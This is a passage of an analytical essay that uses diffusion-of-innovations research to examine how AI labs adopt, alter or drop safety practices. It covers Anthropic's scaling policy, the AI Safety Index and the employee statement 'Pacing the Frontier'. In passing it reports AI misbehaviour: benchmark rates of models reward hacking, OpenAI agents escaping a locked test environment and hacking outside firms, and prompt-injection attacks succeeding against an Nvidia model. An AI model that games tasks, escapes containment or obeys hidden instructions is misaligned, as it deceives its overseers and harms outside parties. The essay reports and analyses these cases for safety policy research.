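| Announced | The lab has said publicly that it uses or will use the practice | A dated policy or statement |
| Used in part | The lab carries out some of the practice, or applies it to some models | Test results, incident reports, outside reviews |
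| Used throughout | The lab carries out all of it for every model it is meant to cover | An independent audit, or records that outsiders can check |
| Altered | The lab has changed the practice from the original or from its own earlier version | A comparison of the two texts, or of what the lab did |
| Dropped | The lab has stopped using or withdrawn something it had adopted | A new version, or evidence that the work stopped |
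| Rejected | The lab considered the practice and decided against it | A stated decision, preferably with reasons |

Each entry needs a date, a source and an answer of yes, no or unknown. A lab can have several entries for one practice, because it may announce the practice, alter it, use part of it and later drop the rest. Without "unknown" as an option, a researcher would have to treat a lab's silence as either adoption or refusal.

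Here is how the scheme applies to Anthropic up to July 2026 and to Cohere at the time of METR's comparison. The practice is a safety framework that follows METR's original pattern, with thresholds, safeguards and a commitment to delay.

| Entry | Anthropic | Cohere |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Yes, in September 2023 | Yes, by December 2025 |
| Used in part | Yes. It activated its third level of safeguards in May 2025 | Unknown |
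| Used throughout | No. Its own review in 2024 found lapses | Unknown |
| Altered | Yes, in several versions | Yes. It has no capability thresholds or conditions for halting, and mostly covers other harms |
| Dropped | Yes, in part. It withdrew the pledge to pause in February 2026 | Unknown |
| Rejected | Unknown | Yes, in part. It gave a reason for leaving out nuclear risks and self-replicating models |

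A simple count would give each company one point, but under the scheme they look very different, though not always to Anthropic's advantage. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that in 2024 it finished one round of tests three days late and left some basic techniques out of others. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Cohere has no such entry, which may mean only that nobody has published a review of its compliance. The scheme can make a lab look worse for admitting its mistakes unless readers pay attention to the unknowns.

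Cohere's framework has no halting conditions, but this is classed as "altered" rather than "rejected" because there is no evidence that the company considered and rejected them. Cohere also left out nuclear risks, which is classed as "rejected" because the company explained its reasons.

The evidence that Anthropic used part of its policy is fairly good, though much of it comes from the company. Karnofsky writes that to stop people from tricking its models into helping with chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic had to build filters into its products, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, rule on requests for exemptions, and make sure that partners selling its models ran the same filters. He believes the company would not have managed this without something very much like the policy, although he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. Anthropic's log lists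 no pause that resulted from the pledge. The pledge may have been largely symbolic, much like an executive pay plan with no grants, even though another part of the policy was changing the company's work.

### Learning or backsliding

Rogers distinguished between people who drop an innovation because they have found something better and people who drop it because it has disappointed them. Both groups have learned something, but a lab can also abandon a practice that works, because it is about to become expensive and most of the benefit goes to other people. Outsiders may be unable to tell which of these reasons led a lab to drop a practice.

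The best evidence of learning is a result that the lab had before its decision and that would persuade someone with nothing to gain from the change. Google DeepMind's team had such results when it cut back its work on sparse autoencoders. Anthropic also has some evidence of this kind, from its work on biological risks. It activated stricter safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, and nine months later it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. This supports its claim that crossing a threshold doesn't produce an alarm clear enough to persuade governments and rivals to act. It doesn't show that a pause would fail to prevent harm from Anthropic's own models. The case against pausing rests mostly on an untested prediction about what competitors would do.

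A less charitable interpretation is that Anthropic revised the policy to escape an obligation, and the timing fits. Two weeks before the revision, Anthropic announced that its newest model had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Under the old policy, crossing that threshold would have obliged Anthropic to make a documented case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. The new policy has no such threshold and no firm commitment to make that case. However, Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, and Karnofsky says he had wanted the change for about a year. Dated drafts from 2025 would help establish whether the design flaws or the approaching threshold first prompted the revision.

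A longer record of changes can also help show whether a lab is learning, because some of its revisions should then make its work harder. Anthropic's log includes revisions that make its work harder and others that make it easier. In 2024, after missing its deadline, the company extended the interval between tests from three months to six. In March 2025, it added a threshold for models that could help governments build weapons. In May 2025, the month it activated its stricter security standard, it narrowed that standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. In April 2026, it allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, to request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers.

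The replacement has to serve some of the same purpose as the pledge it replaced. By April 2026 Anthropic had met two goals on its new roadmap, but one was to launch some ambitious security research projects, which it could achieve just by starting them. It would be stronger evidence if Anthropic published a report that damaged its own commercial interests, or if outside reviewers with full access agreed with its conclusions. Williams and Freund note that outside review is compulsory only in narrow circumstances, so Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has the same main parts as version 3.0.

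Researchers can also compare Anthropic's later behaviour with its stated reasons for dropping the pledge. If the problem with pausing is that rivals would carry on, Anthropic should be campaigning hard for rules that bind everyone, and Williams and Freund think its efforts have fallen short of that. It should also be willing to restore the pledge if the other leading labs make the same one. If it still refused, competition would no longer explain why it had dropped the pledge.

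## When a lab does not adopt a technique, where does the cause lie, and who bears the consequences?

When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, it cited its competitors as the reason, while many critics held the company itself responsible. Diffusion researchers also have to decide where the cause lies when a farmer, a hospital or a lab does not adopt an innovation. It may lie with the non-adopter, with the system around it, or with the innovation, which may be less useful than it looks.

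### Drivers, cars and alarm clocks

Rogers, following the psychologists Caplan and Nelson, defined individual blame as the tendency to hold people responsible for their own problems, and system blame as the tendency to hold the system they belong to responsible. He thought diffusion researchers relied far too much on individual blame.

One of Rogers's examples is road safety. Until the mid-1960s, American campaigns urged drivers to slow down, buckle up and stay sober, but the accident rate kept climbing. Then Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) drew attention to the design of cars and roads. In 1966, new federal safety laws required more padding on dashboards, stronger bumpers, and impact absorbers in front of bridge supports. The fatality rate fell from then on. Rogers does not separate the effect of these laws from other changes at the time, and he accepts that drivers mattered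 too. When the government cut the speed limit to 55 miles per hour in late 1973 to save fuel, deaths promptly dropped about 16 percent below the long-term trend.

In another example, a training programme in Chicago tried to make unemployed black men more employable by teaching them the importance of punctuality. It achieved little. Caplan and Nelson found that only a quarter of the trainees had an alarm clock or a wristwatch, and that many had to travel from the inner city to suburban workplaces on unreliable public transport. They suggested giving the trainees alarm clocks, but the programme, which could spend thousands of dollars on training, rejected the idea as inappropriate and unrealistic.

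Rogers also separates cause from blame. Researchers can find the cause of an event from evidence, whereas blame depends partly on values. A trainee may have been late because he had no alarm clock, but whether he deserves blame depends on such things as whether he could have afforded one. Rogers thought researchers had often accepted their sponsors' opinion about who was to blame and then reported it as a scientific finding about the cause.

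Late adopters tend to get the most blame. Farm advisers and others who promoted innovations called them irrational or resistant to change, but in some cases they were right not to adopt, because the innovation suited them less well given their smaller operations and lack of money. When advisers stopped contacting people they considered hopeless, those people had less information and help and were even less likely to adopt. A safety researcher who sends new results only to the labs that usually listen could have the same effect on the other labs.

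Convenience is another reason researchers tend to blame individuals. Most of them knew how to survey potential adopters, so they looked for causes that such a survey could find. Similarly, reading the policies of nine AI companies is much easier than measuring the competition between them.

### The AI Safety Index

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades each company, which makes it easy to read as a list of who is to blame. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition in July 2026. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and arranged it under 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for keeping control of much more capable AI), governance, and information sharing.

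Seven outside experts read the evidence and graded the companies from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0) in the domains they knew about. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the six domains to get an overall score. It kept the individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the experts disagreed.

| Company | Score | Grade | Has published a safety framework | Answered the institute's survey |
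|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | No | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | No | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | No | No |

(The institute's text also gives OpenAI a C+ in one place, but the table rounds every score down.)

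A company that didn't answer the 35-question survey could lose marks twice, because answering is one of the ten indicators for information sharing and not answering gave the experts less evidence of the company's good practices. The institute acknowledges that it is hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true. It did not grade some important precautions, such as spending on the security of model weights, because companies rarely disclose them. This problem may be getting worse, since Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that frontier labs are disclosing less.

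The experts had no common rule for interpreting a lack of information. When they looked at how companies treat whistleblowers, some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation there.

Independent tests of the models help to show how much of a company's low grade is due to missing documentation. Mistral and DeepSeek did much worse than the other companies on safety benchmarks, so missing documentation does not fully explain their failing grades. Alibaba did better on the benchmarks than the experts expected, which makes it more likely that its low overall grade is partly due to how little it has published.

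Even a perfectly accurate grade would not show why a lab had done badly. Anthropic and xAI are both American companies competing in the same market, so competition alone can't explain why one scored 2.66 and the other 0.65. Z.ai and DeepSeek both operate under Chinese law, yet one scored nearly twice as much as the other. Something about the individual companies must account for these differences, though it could be their size or market position rather than their attitude. Competition better explains what the companies have in common, such as the fact that none of them got more than a D+ for existential safety. A researcher who looks only at the ranking will tend to find individual causes, because a pressure that holds every company back equally does not change the order.

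Chinese companies make fewer voluntary commitments than American ones, but they face binding rules, including security assessments before they release a model. The institute explained this to its experts to make the comparison fairer. Its recommendations for Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek are less even-handed. It credits their ratings largely to Chinese regulation rather than to their own safety leadership, but blames the companies themselves for what they don't do, calling their reliance on government guidance "complete passivity".

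The Future of Life Institute does recognise system causes. In a summary of the Index, it explains that competition may reward profit over safety, and that it publishes the grades to counter this with reputational pressure. If that works, grading individual companies changes the system they compete in. But the grades would have this effect whether or not they correctly identified the cause of each company's failings.

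### Six explanations for not adopting

To find out why a lab hasn't adopted a safety technique, a researcher needs observations that would differ depending on the explanation. Six common explanations follow.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | The lab adopts the technique soon after its rivals do, or supports a rule that would bind them all | It still refuses after all its rivals have adopted |
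| Cost | It adopts when the technique becomes cheaper, or uses it only on its most dangerous models | It pays for more expensive techniques that do less |
| The technique has only worked on small models | It adopts after a successful test on a large model | Successful tests on large models already exist |
| The inventors have not published the details | It tried to copy the technique and failed, then succeeded when the inventors released their code | Other outsiders have managed to copy it |
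| The technique does not suit the lab's product | Labs with similar products also reject it, and labs with different products use it | A lab with a very similar product uses it without trouble |
| Unwillingness | It refuses a technique that is cheap, proven, published and suitable, even after its rivals adopt it | It adopts promptly once a particular obstacle is gone |

Several explanations can be true at once, and explaining why a lab did not adopt a technique doesn't necessarily excuse the lab. For example, a university team may be unable to test its technique on a frontier model because only the labs have one. A lab that refuses to run the test can then keep saying that the technique is unproven at scale. The lack of testing does help explain why the lab has not adopted the technique, but the lab is responsible for that lack.

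Whether a technique suits a product often depends on how the lab releases its models. A lab that runs a model on its own computers can put a filter between the model and the user. If it publishes the model's weights instead, anyone can run the model without the filter. A lab that published its weights would therefore score lower on a scorecard that gave points for filters, though one could still ask whether it should have published them.

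The institute found that none of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial, a controlled experiment to measure how much a model helps people do harm, on the flagship model that the experts assessed. Since even the most careful labs left this out, a shared obstacle is a more likely cause than a separate lack of will at each of the nine. The obvious candidates are cost and the slowness that Anthropic complained of when it revised its policy.

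Whistleblowing policies are different because a company can write one cheaply and without slowing its research, whatever the size of its models. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published one. Two direct rivals have published theirs, so competition is a poor explanation for the other seven. Unwillingness looks more likely, although a company may also fear the legal consequences or not have got round to it. Meta, for example, had not published its policy but told the institute about it in the survey.

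Competition explains the retreat from pauses much better. According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own, and some now make their commitments depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reads the report as a sign that the labs' voluntary system is eroding before governments have replaced it with anything durable. Four rival companies moving the same way suggests a common pressure, but they could also be imitating one another, since one company's retreat makes the next one's less embarrassing.

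### "Pacing the Frontier"

Employees of the labs have also blamed the system. On 28 July 2026 they published a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which had more than 1,200 signatures by the next day, including those of senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They warned that automating AI research could make capabilities grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a coordinated slowdown would need, but they did not call for a slowdown.

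Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but if both do so, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. For example, two labs might each be considering a precaution that costs $10 million. Each lab that takes it lowers the risk of a disaster that would hurt both, a benefit worth $15 million to each. A lab that takes it alone also loses $20 million of business to its rival.

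| | Lab B takes the precaution | Lab B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A takes it** | Both gain $20 million | A loses $15 million, B gains $35 million |
| **Lab A does not** | A gains $35 million, B loses $15 million | Neither gains or loses |

Whatever lab B does, lab A is better off without the precaution, and the same is true of B. So neither takes it, though both would gain if they both did. It would be a mistake to explain A's refusal by its managers' character, because more reasonable managers who cared only about its profits would also refuse.

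The signatories know a great deal about the pressure they describe. Some of their comments, which Zvi Mowshowitz collected in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, are blunter than the statement. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that nobody is willing to stop alone and that survival depends on coordinating to slow down. Jason Wolfe, also at OpenAI, wrote that competition rewards whoever is willing to move fastest and accept the most risk.

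But the executives who signed also help set the pace, and it suits them if the cause lies elsewhere. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a longstanding critic of the labs, objected to the mild wording. He wrote that if experts disagreed this badly about whether a bridge was safe, someone would close it at once.

The number of signatures is also less informative than it looks. Mowshowitz quotes a count from the first evening, when 546 of the signatories worked at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google or DeepMind. Based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that is 9.8, 3.3 and 1.9 percent of their employees. Employees who didn't sign may have disagreed, been afraid to sign, been on holiday or never seen it. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that even the signatories do not agree on everything.

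The statement is good evidence that many people inside the labs think competition stops their employers from slowing down. It has little bearing on practices that don't slow a lab down much, such as publishing a whistleblowing policy. Competitive pressure is real, but it doesn't cause a company to leave such a policy unpublished, so a company that cites it as the reason is making an excuse.

### Labs as car makers

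System blame is most persuasive when the people involved have little power. The Chicago trainees could not reroute the buses, and a poor farmer could not redesign the seed. It is less persuasive for the leading AI labs, which are rich and few in number and help to write the rules they compete under. They are more like the car manufacturer in Rogers's example than the driver.

In that example, "the system" included the manufacturers, so when people blamed the system, they stopped lecturing drivers and started telling particular companies to build safer cars. Rogers gives a similar case in which a drug company's posters blamed parents for letting their children eat lead paint, rather than the landlords who used it or the companies that made it. His criticism is a defense of people blamed for conditions they could not change, and a much weaker defense of companies that could change them.

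The labs' political activity shows that they have some influence over these conditions. The Future of Life Institute's experts noted that OpenAI opposed SB 53, California's AI safety law, reversed its position on legislation in Illinois within a month, and was connected to the political fundraising group Leading the Future. They described Google DeepMind as largely uncooperative on policy, despite its chief executive's reassuring public statements. In the example of the two labs, a law requiring both to take the precaution would leave each $20 million better off, so a lab really in that position should want such a law. If it lobbies against one, competition becomes a less convincing explanation for its behaviour, unless it has a specific objection, for example that the law is badly written or leaves out foreign rivals.

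OpenAI has also called for global institutions that could slow development when needed, and both it and Anthropic endorsed "Pacing the Frontier". But no company has offered to slow down first, and the institute points out that every lab's offer depends on several well-resourced companies, including some in China, stopping at the same time on terms that everyone can verify.

Some lawmakers want the labs to take more responsibility for solving the problem. In a September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the legislators who led the drafting of three state AI safety laws called on the labs to work together to prevent a catastrophe from their own "rush to build highly capable AI systems". They thought coordinated efforts to pace development were probably the only way to prevent one. A few weeks earlier, the employees had asked the government to make coordination possible.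 Both groups have a point. The labs could agree on a good deal without waiting for the federal government, but competition law may limit what rivals can agree on, as one of the OpenAI signatories noted, and no American company can bind a Chinese one.

It is therefore reasonable to say that competition causes much of the labs' reluctance to slow down and still hold the leading labs responsible for that reluctance, because they have more power than anyone except governments to change the competition. A smaller company such as Mistral is less responsible because it could stop work tomorrow without affecting the competition much, but its small influence does not excuse its weak results on safety benchmarks.

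### Who benefits when an innovation spreads?

The spread of an innovation can leave some people worse off than others, even when the innovation works and people have good reasons for adopting it early or late. Rogers's fourth criticism of diffusion research was that it had largely ignored this. Farmers with more land, money and schooling usually adopt first and earn extra profits by doing so, which helps them afford the next innovation. Poorer farmers adopt later and gain less. The people who most need an innovation are generally the last to adopt it, which Rogers called the innovativeness-needs paradox.

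Development agencies often made this worse. They could not visit every farmer, so they concentrated on the wealthy, educated ones who were easiest to convince and whose large farms added the most to total production. The agencies expected the benefits to trickle down to everyone else, but by the 1970s many development planners had come to see that expectation as an excuse for not dealing with inequality.

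Röling and colleagues (1976) argued that diffusion researchers had contributed to the gap between rich and poor farmers by studying only how innovations already spread. A survey can show that rich farmers adopt first under the existing programme, but not what would happen under a different one. In a field experiment in Kenya, Röling's team brought suitable innovations to poorer farmers through a special programme instead of waiting for them to copy richer ones. Shingi and Mody tried something similar in India in the same year. Rogers reports that both approaches narrowed the gap somewhat, even without wider changes in who held land and power.

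These experiments suggest that late adoption resulted partly from how the agencies chose to spread the innovation. They do not show that a good programme can overcome any obstacle. Several Latin American researchers argued that new farming methods could do little for the poor until the distribution of power changed, and two local experiments are not enough to refute that argument.

AI safety researchers may also find it easiest to work with the labs that already agree with them. But unlike in farming, the early adopter of a costly precaution could be the one that falls behind, and the public bears most of the risk.

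### Does safety research help reckless labs?

Some people concerned about AI risk take this reasoning further and argue that, without regulation, more safety research could make a catastrophe more likely. They assume that labs ahead in capability pull further ahead, that caution slows a lab down, that reckless labs are more dangerous than cautious ones, and that only cautious labs adopt new safety techniques voluntarily. From this they conclude that each new technique further burdens the cautious labs and helps a reckless one take the lead.

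The evidence for the first premise is weak so far. If small leads grew quickly, the gaps between the best models should be widening, but Stanford HAI describes these models as nearly indistinguishable. The premise could become true if AI systems take over AI research, which is also when it would matter most, because the lab with the best model would then have the best researcher too. "Pacing the Frontier" raises this concern.

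Caution can cost a lab money. Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model. Yet the three labs with the best grades in the AI Safety Index are also among the leaders in capability, and DeepSeek, which got an F, did not have a model in the top ten when the institute chose its companies. This doesn't show that caution does a lab no commercial harm, because a successful lab can afford a large safety team. Rogers raised the same doubt about innovators when he asked whether their wealth leads them to innovate or results from their innovations.

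Some safety work also improves the product. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the company Gray Swan's tests for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8 percent of cases and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent. Customers want a model that does the work, so a lab has a commercial reason to fix this. The second premise is much more plausible for precautions such as delaying a release, which customers either do not notice or dislike.

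The third premise is true if the labs are equally capable, but they usually aren't. In July 2026, according to Axios, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked at least two outside companies. That same month, the AI Safety Index had ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment. A less capable lab with worse precautions might not have had a model that could do this, but it might also have failed to notice or report such an incident. The most dangerous lab would be both reckless and in the lead, which is why the argument depends heavily on the first two premises.

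The fourth premise has better support. Five of the nine companies in the Index have published safety frameworks and four have not, and the press release for the previous edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), announced that the top performers were widening the gap. But the division is not fixed. Meta climbed from sixth place to fourth in the next edition, and Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI announced in late 2026 that it would allow some form of embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside the company. Regulation may explain part of Meta's improvement, since the institute notes that companies were updating their frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. That would fit the argument's prediction that rules will influence labs that persuasion does not.

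The argument also depends on cautious labs continuing to adopt techniques as they fall behind, which they may not do. Four of the leading labs have weakened their pledges to pause. If labs drop any precaution that becomes too burdensome, safety research won't make them lose the lead, but it also won't provide much protection from the risks that require the most burdensome precautions.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow without some numbers. Suppose a cautious lab has a 60 percent chance of being the first to build a very powerful system, and a reckless lab has a 40 percent chance. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if the cautious lab is first and 30 percent if the reckless lab is, or 18 percent overall. Now suppose the cautious lab adopts a new technique that makes its own system safer but slows the lab down.

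| Cautious lab's chance of being first after adopting | Overall risk if the technique cuts its own risk from 10% to 5% | Overall risk if it cuts it only to 9% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (no slowdown) | 15% | 17.4% |
| 50% | 17.5% | 19.5% |
| 40% | 20% | 21.6% |

The more effective technique is worth adopting as long as the lab's chance of being first stays above 48 percent, and the less effective one only if that chance stays above about 57 percent. These figures are invented. They still illustrate that the argument is a good reason to avoid techniques that slow a lab a lot and protect people only a little, but not to avoid those that take little compute, such as the linear probe that DeepMind's researchers found very effective at spotting harmful requests.

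Regulation would help by slowing the reckless lab too, if governments could enforce it everywhere that mattered. Another option is to design the innovation for those who would otherwise adopt it last, as Röling and colleagues did in Kenya. For AI, that could mean techniques that are cheap, easy to copy, and built into the model so that they still work when somebody else runs it. iAfrica reports that an open-weight Nvidia model was the most vulnerable in Gray Swan's tests of malicious instructions hidden in the material a model reads. The attacks on it succeeded 94.3 percent of the time. Gray Swan is now releasing twelve new safety benchmarks developed with Nvidia. Benchmarks only measure a problem, so the next thing to check is whether Nvidia's later models do any better on them.

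## How do we know when and why a lab adopted a technique?

Many explanations of a lab's behaviour depend on dates. If a lab starts using a filter a month after its closest rival, competition is a plausible reason, but if the lab had already been using it for a year, the rival's decision can't have been the cause. Diffusion researchers usually got dates by asking people to remember them. Researchers who study AI labs mostly rely on what the labs publish, which avoids some errors of memory but introduces other errors.

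### The recall problem

Most diffusion researchers followed Ryan and Gross and interviewed people once, after the innovation had spread. According to *Contributions and Criticisms of Diffusion Research*, a chapter of Rogers's 1983 book, a 1968 count found that about 88 percent of 1,084 studies were one-time surveys. About 6 percent gathered data at two or more points in time, and another 6 percent were field experiments. Rogers thought the proportions had hardly changed by 1983.

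In a one-time survey, researchers can learn about the past only from people's memories. The Iowa farmers Gross interviewed in 1941 were recalling decisions they had made up to thirteen years earlier. Rogers expected people to remember better if the innovation mattered a lot to them and they had adopted it recently. But he had little confidence in people's accounts of when they began to like an innovation they had adopted ten years earlier, even if they were trying to be accurate.

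One remedy is to study recent innovations. Researchers in Iowa later studied a weed spray and antibiotics in pig feed partly because most farmers had adopted both within the previous ten years and could be expected to remember doing so. But Rogers points out that choosing innovations that have just spread quickly makes the pro-innovation bias worse.

Even if respondents remember perfectly, a researcher using a one-time survey can confuse cause and effect. Rogers called one version of this mistake "yesterday's innovativeness", in which the researcher asks when people adopted but measures their characteristics at the time of the survey. A farmer who first planted hybrid corn in 1931 reported his income in 1941, after ten years of better harvests, so that income can't have caused him to adopt the seed. His schooling is a safer explanation, because he had almost certainly finished it before the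 seed arrived.

A cause has to come before its effect, vary with it, and have some way of producing it. A one-time survey can show only that the two vary together. Rogers preferred field experiments, such as offering people in one village a payment for adopting family planning and offering none in another.

The same mistake is easy to make with AI labs. A researcher might find in 2026 that the labs with the largest safety teams were the first to publish safety frameworks, and conclude that large teams lead to frameworks. But a lab may have hired many of those people to carry out its framework.

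### Checking memory against records

To measure how accurately people remember, researchers need a record made at the time. Rogers cites Menzel's 1957 work and Coughenour's 1965 work on farmers as evidence that people's recall is not completely accurate, but he doesn't report how large the errors were. In Columbia University's study of doctors and a new drug, Coleman and his colleagues checked the doctors' answers against drugstores' prescription records. These records make a good check because pharmacists kept them for their own purposes, without knowing that researchers would use them. They can show when a doctor prescribed the drug, but not why.

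In *The Past Is the Past or Is It*, Golden (1992) asked chief executives to describe their firms' current strategies, then asked them two years later to recall what those strategies had been. Fifty-eight percent of the later accounts did not agree with the earlier reports, which Golden had validated. The errors seemed systematic, and he suggested that the executives had either forgotten or were trying to make their past behaviour look better.

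If people's errors in recalling dates are random, some will give dates that are too early and others too late, and the average may still be about right. Systematic errors don't cancel out. If every lab's managers remember caring about a risk a year before they did, interviewing more managers will make a researcher more confident in the wrong date.

Miller, Cardinal and Glick (1997) re-examined Golden's study in *Retrospective reports in organizational research* and concluded that the situation was "not so dire". They argued that retrospective reports are usable if the questions that produce them are reliable and valid. Reliability matters because someone with a perfect memory can still give two different answers to a vague question. An executive whose firm is partly cautious and partly adventurous might call it cautious one day and adventurous the next, and a researcher who compared the two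 answers would mistake her indecision for forgetting.

Golden (1997) replied in *Further remarks on retrospective accounts in organizational and strategic management research* that his critics had left out important aspects of his research and compared it with studies that were not comparable. He also thought that researchers had responded to his warning by taking more precautions with retrospective data, not by giving it up entirely.

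The 58 percent is therefore not a general error rate for managers' memories, and researchers should not apply it directly to AI labs. Answering a question about strategy requires judgement, whereas "Did you use this filter on the model you released in May?" has a definite answer. Asking why the lab used the filter is much more like Golden's question, and his executives gave wrong answers after only two years. Most of the decisions that interest AI safety researchers are at least two years old or soon will be.

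### What labs leave behind

An outsider who wants to date a lab's adoption of a technique has several kinds of evidence to choose from.

| Source | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| System card, a report on a model's tests and safeguards that a lab publishes with the model | The lab says it used the technique by that date | The lab may have started months earlier, or left out techniques it also used |
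| Research paper | The lab had tried the technique | The lab may never have used it on a product, and may have delayed the paper |
| Policy | The lab had promised to use the technique | The lab may not have kept the promise |
| Staff interview | Why the lab acted, and who objected | Hindsight, loyalty, and confidentiality agreements |
| Leak | Something that the lab did not want to publish | The leaker chose what to reveal, and outsiders may be unable to check it |

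Late publication can reverse the order in which labs seem to have adopted a technique. Suppose Lab A starts using a technique in January but first mentions it in October, when it releases a new model. Lab B starts in May and publishes a paper in June. A researcher who relies on these documents will conclude that Lab B adopted the technique first and Lab A copied it.

Some publication delays are deliberate. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and required more people to approve publication. Former researchers said the company had become wary of publishing papers that might help competitors or make its own models look worse than theirs.

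Labs also do safety research that they never publish. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work was unpublished. A senior researcher at Anthropic said that year that staff were generally free to publish, but that teams weighed how useful a paper would be against the effort of writing it. An outsider who counted papers would miss some techniques these labs had developed, and perhaps adopted.

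It is much less clear why the work stays unpublished. Some people suspect that labs withhold safety techniques to gain a commercial advantage or avoid regulators' attention. Self-driving car companies have been reluctant to share crash data, partly because they see what they learn about safety as a competitive edge, but for AI labs such motives are still largely speculation. Most of the work probably goes unpublished because researchers lack time or the results are too minor to be worth a paper. Labs also have a good safety reason to withhold some of it, since a paper on how to get past a safeguard could help people who want to do so.

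### Promises to the White House

In 2023 fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on subjects such as testing models before release and protecting model weights from theft. Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for public evidence that the sixteen companies had kept these commitments.

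The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, which gave them 480 scores to assign. They used only what the companies had released by the end of 2024, and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They thought this was fairer because each company could control its own score by deciding what to publish. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points, and Apple scored lowest, with four. The average was 53 percent.

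A company got a point if the researchers found a document showing that it had done what the indicator required. A zero means only that they did not find one. Salesforce, for example, pays outsiders who report security flaws in its systems, but it got no point for this because it didn't specify that the programme covered its AI systems. The programme may well have covered them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and note that seven of the eight commitments did not require companies to publish anything. They also found that companies often removed documents from their websites or placed them several pages deep.

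The problem is worst for security. Outside the company, a detailed description of how a lab protects its model weights is most useful to someone who wants to steal them. The researchers recognise this, but argue that because at least one company had met each security indicator, others could probably say more without helping thieves. That is a fair criticism of the companies' openness, but it doesn't show how good their security was.

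Points can also overstate adoption. Eight of the companies made no models that produce sound or images, yet all eight got full marks for labelling such content as AI-generated because they had nothing to label.

The scoring required a lot of judgement, even with the documents in hand. Two of the researchers scored every indicator independently and disagreed on 117 of the 480 before the team settled on final scores. The paper also gives two different averages for the security of model weights, 17 percent and 22.9 percent, because Palantir has a zero in the introduction and 100 percent in the tables. One inconsistent entry could change the average this much because there were only sixteen companies.

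The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 41. Wang and colleagues present this as a correlation. Concluding that membership led companies to keep their promises would repeat the mistake of explaining a farmer's choice in 1931 by his income in 1941, because membership was recorded as of December 2024. Amazon and Meta had joined only in May 2024, ten months after they made their commitments, so membership can't explain anything they did in those ten months.

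### Silence about safety tests

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated missing information from missing practices more carefully in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They collected information on 30 AI agents, which are systems that can carry out tasks such as booking a trip or updating a company's records with little human help. For each agent they filled in 45 fields, writing "None found" if they found no public information and "None" if they confirmed that the agent lacked the feature.

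Researchers found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 AI agents they examined, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Of the 240 entries on safety, 135 were empty. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries but received substantive comments on only four agents.

The 30 entries are products, several of them from the same company, and thirteen are business platforms from firms such as HubSpot and Salesforce. This result therefore doesn't show that 25 labs don't test for safety. Nearly all the agents run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which publish safety tests of their models. Staufer and colleagues deliberately left those tests out because an agent can be dangerous in ways its underlying model is not, for example if it follows malicious instructions hidden on a web page.

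Companies can also test their systems without publishing the results. HubSpot's agents went through penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break into a system, but HubSpot did not publish the methods or the results. A researcher who counted only published results would group HubSpot with companies that had done no testing.

The number of agents tested can be estimated by dividing the number with published results by the share of testers that publish:

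agents tested = agents with published results / share of tested agents whose results are published

Since nobody knows that share, the five agents with published results are compatible with very different amounts of testing.

| Share of tested agents whose results are published | Agents tested, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| All | 5 |
| Half | 10 |
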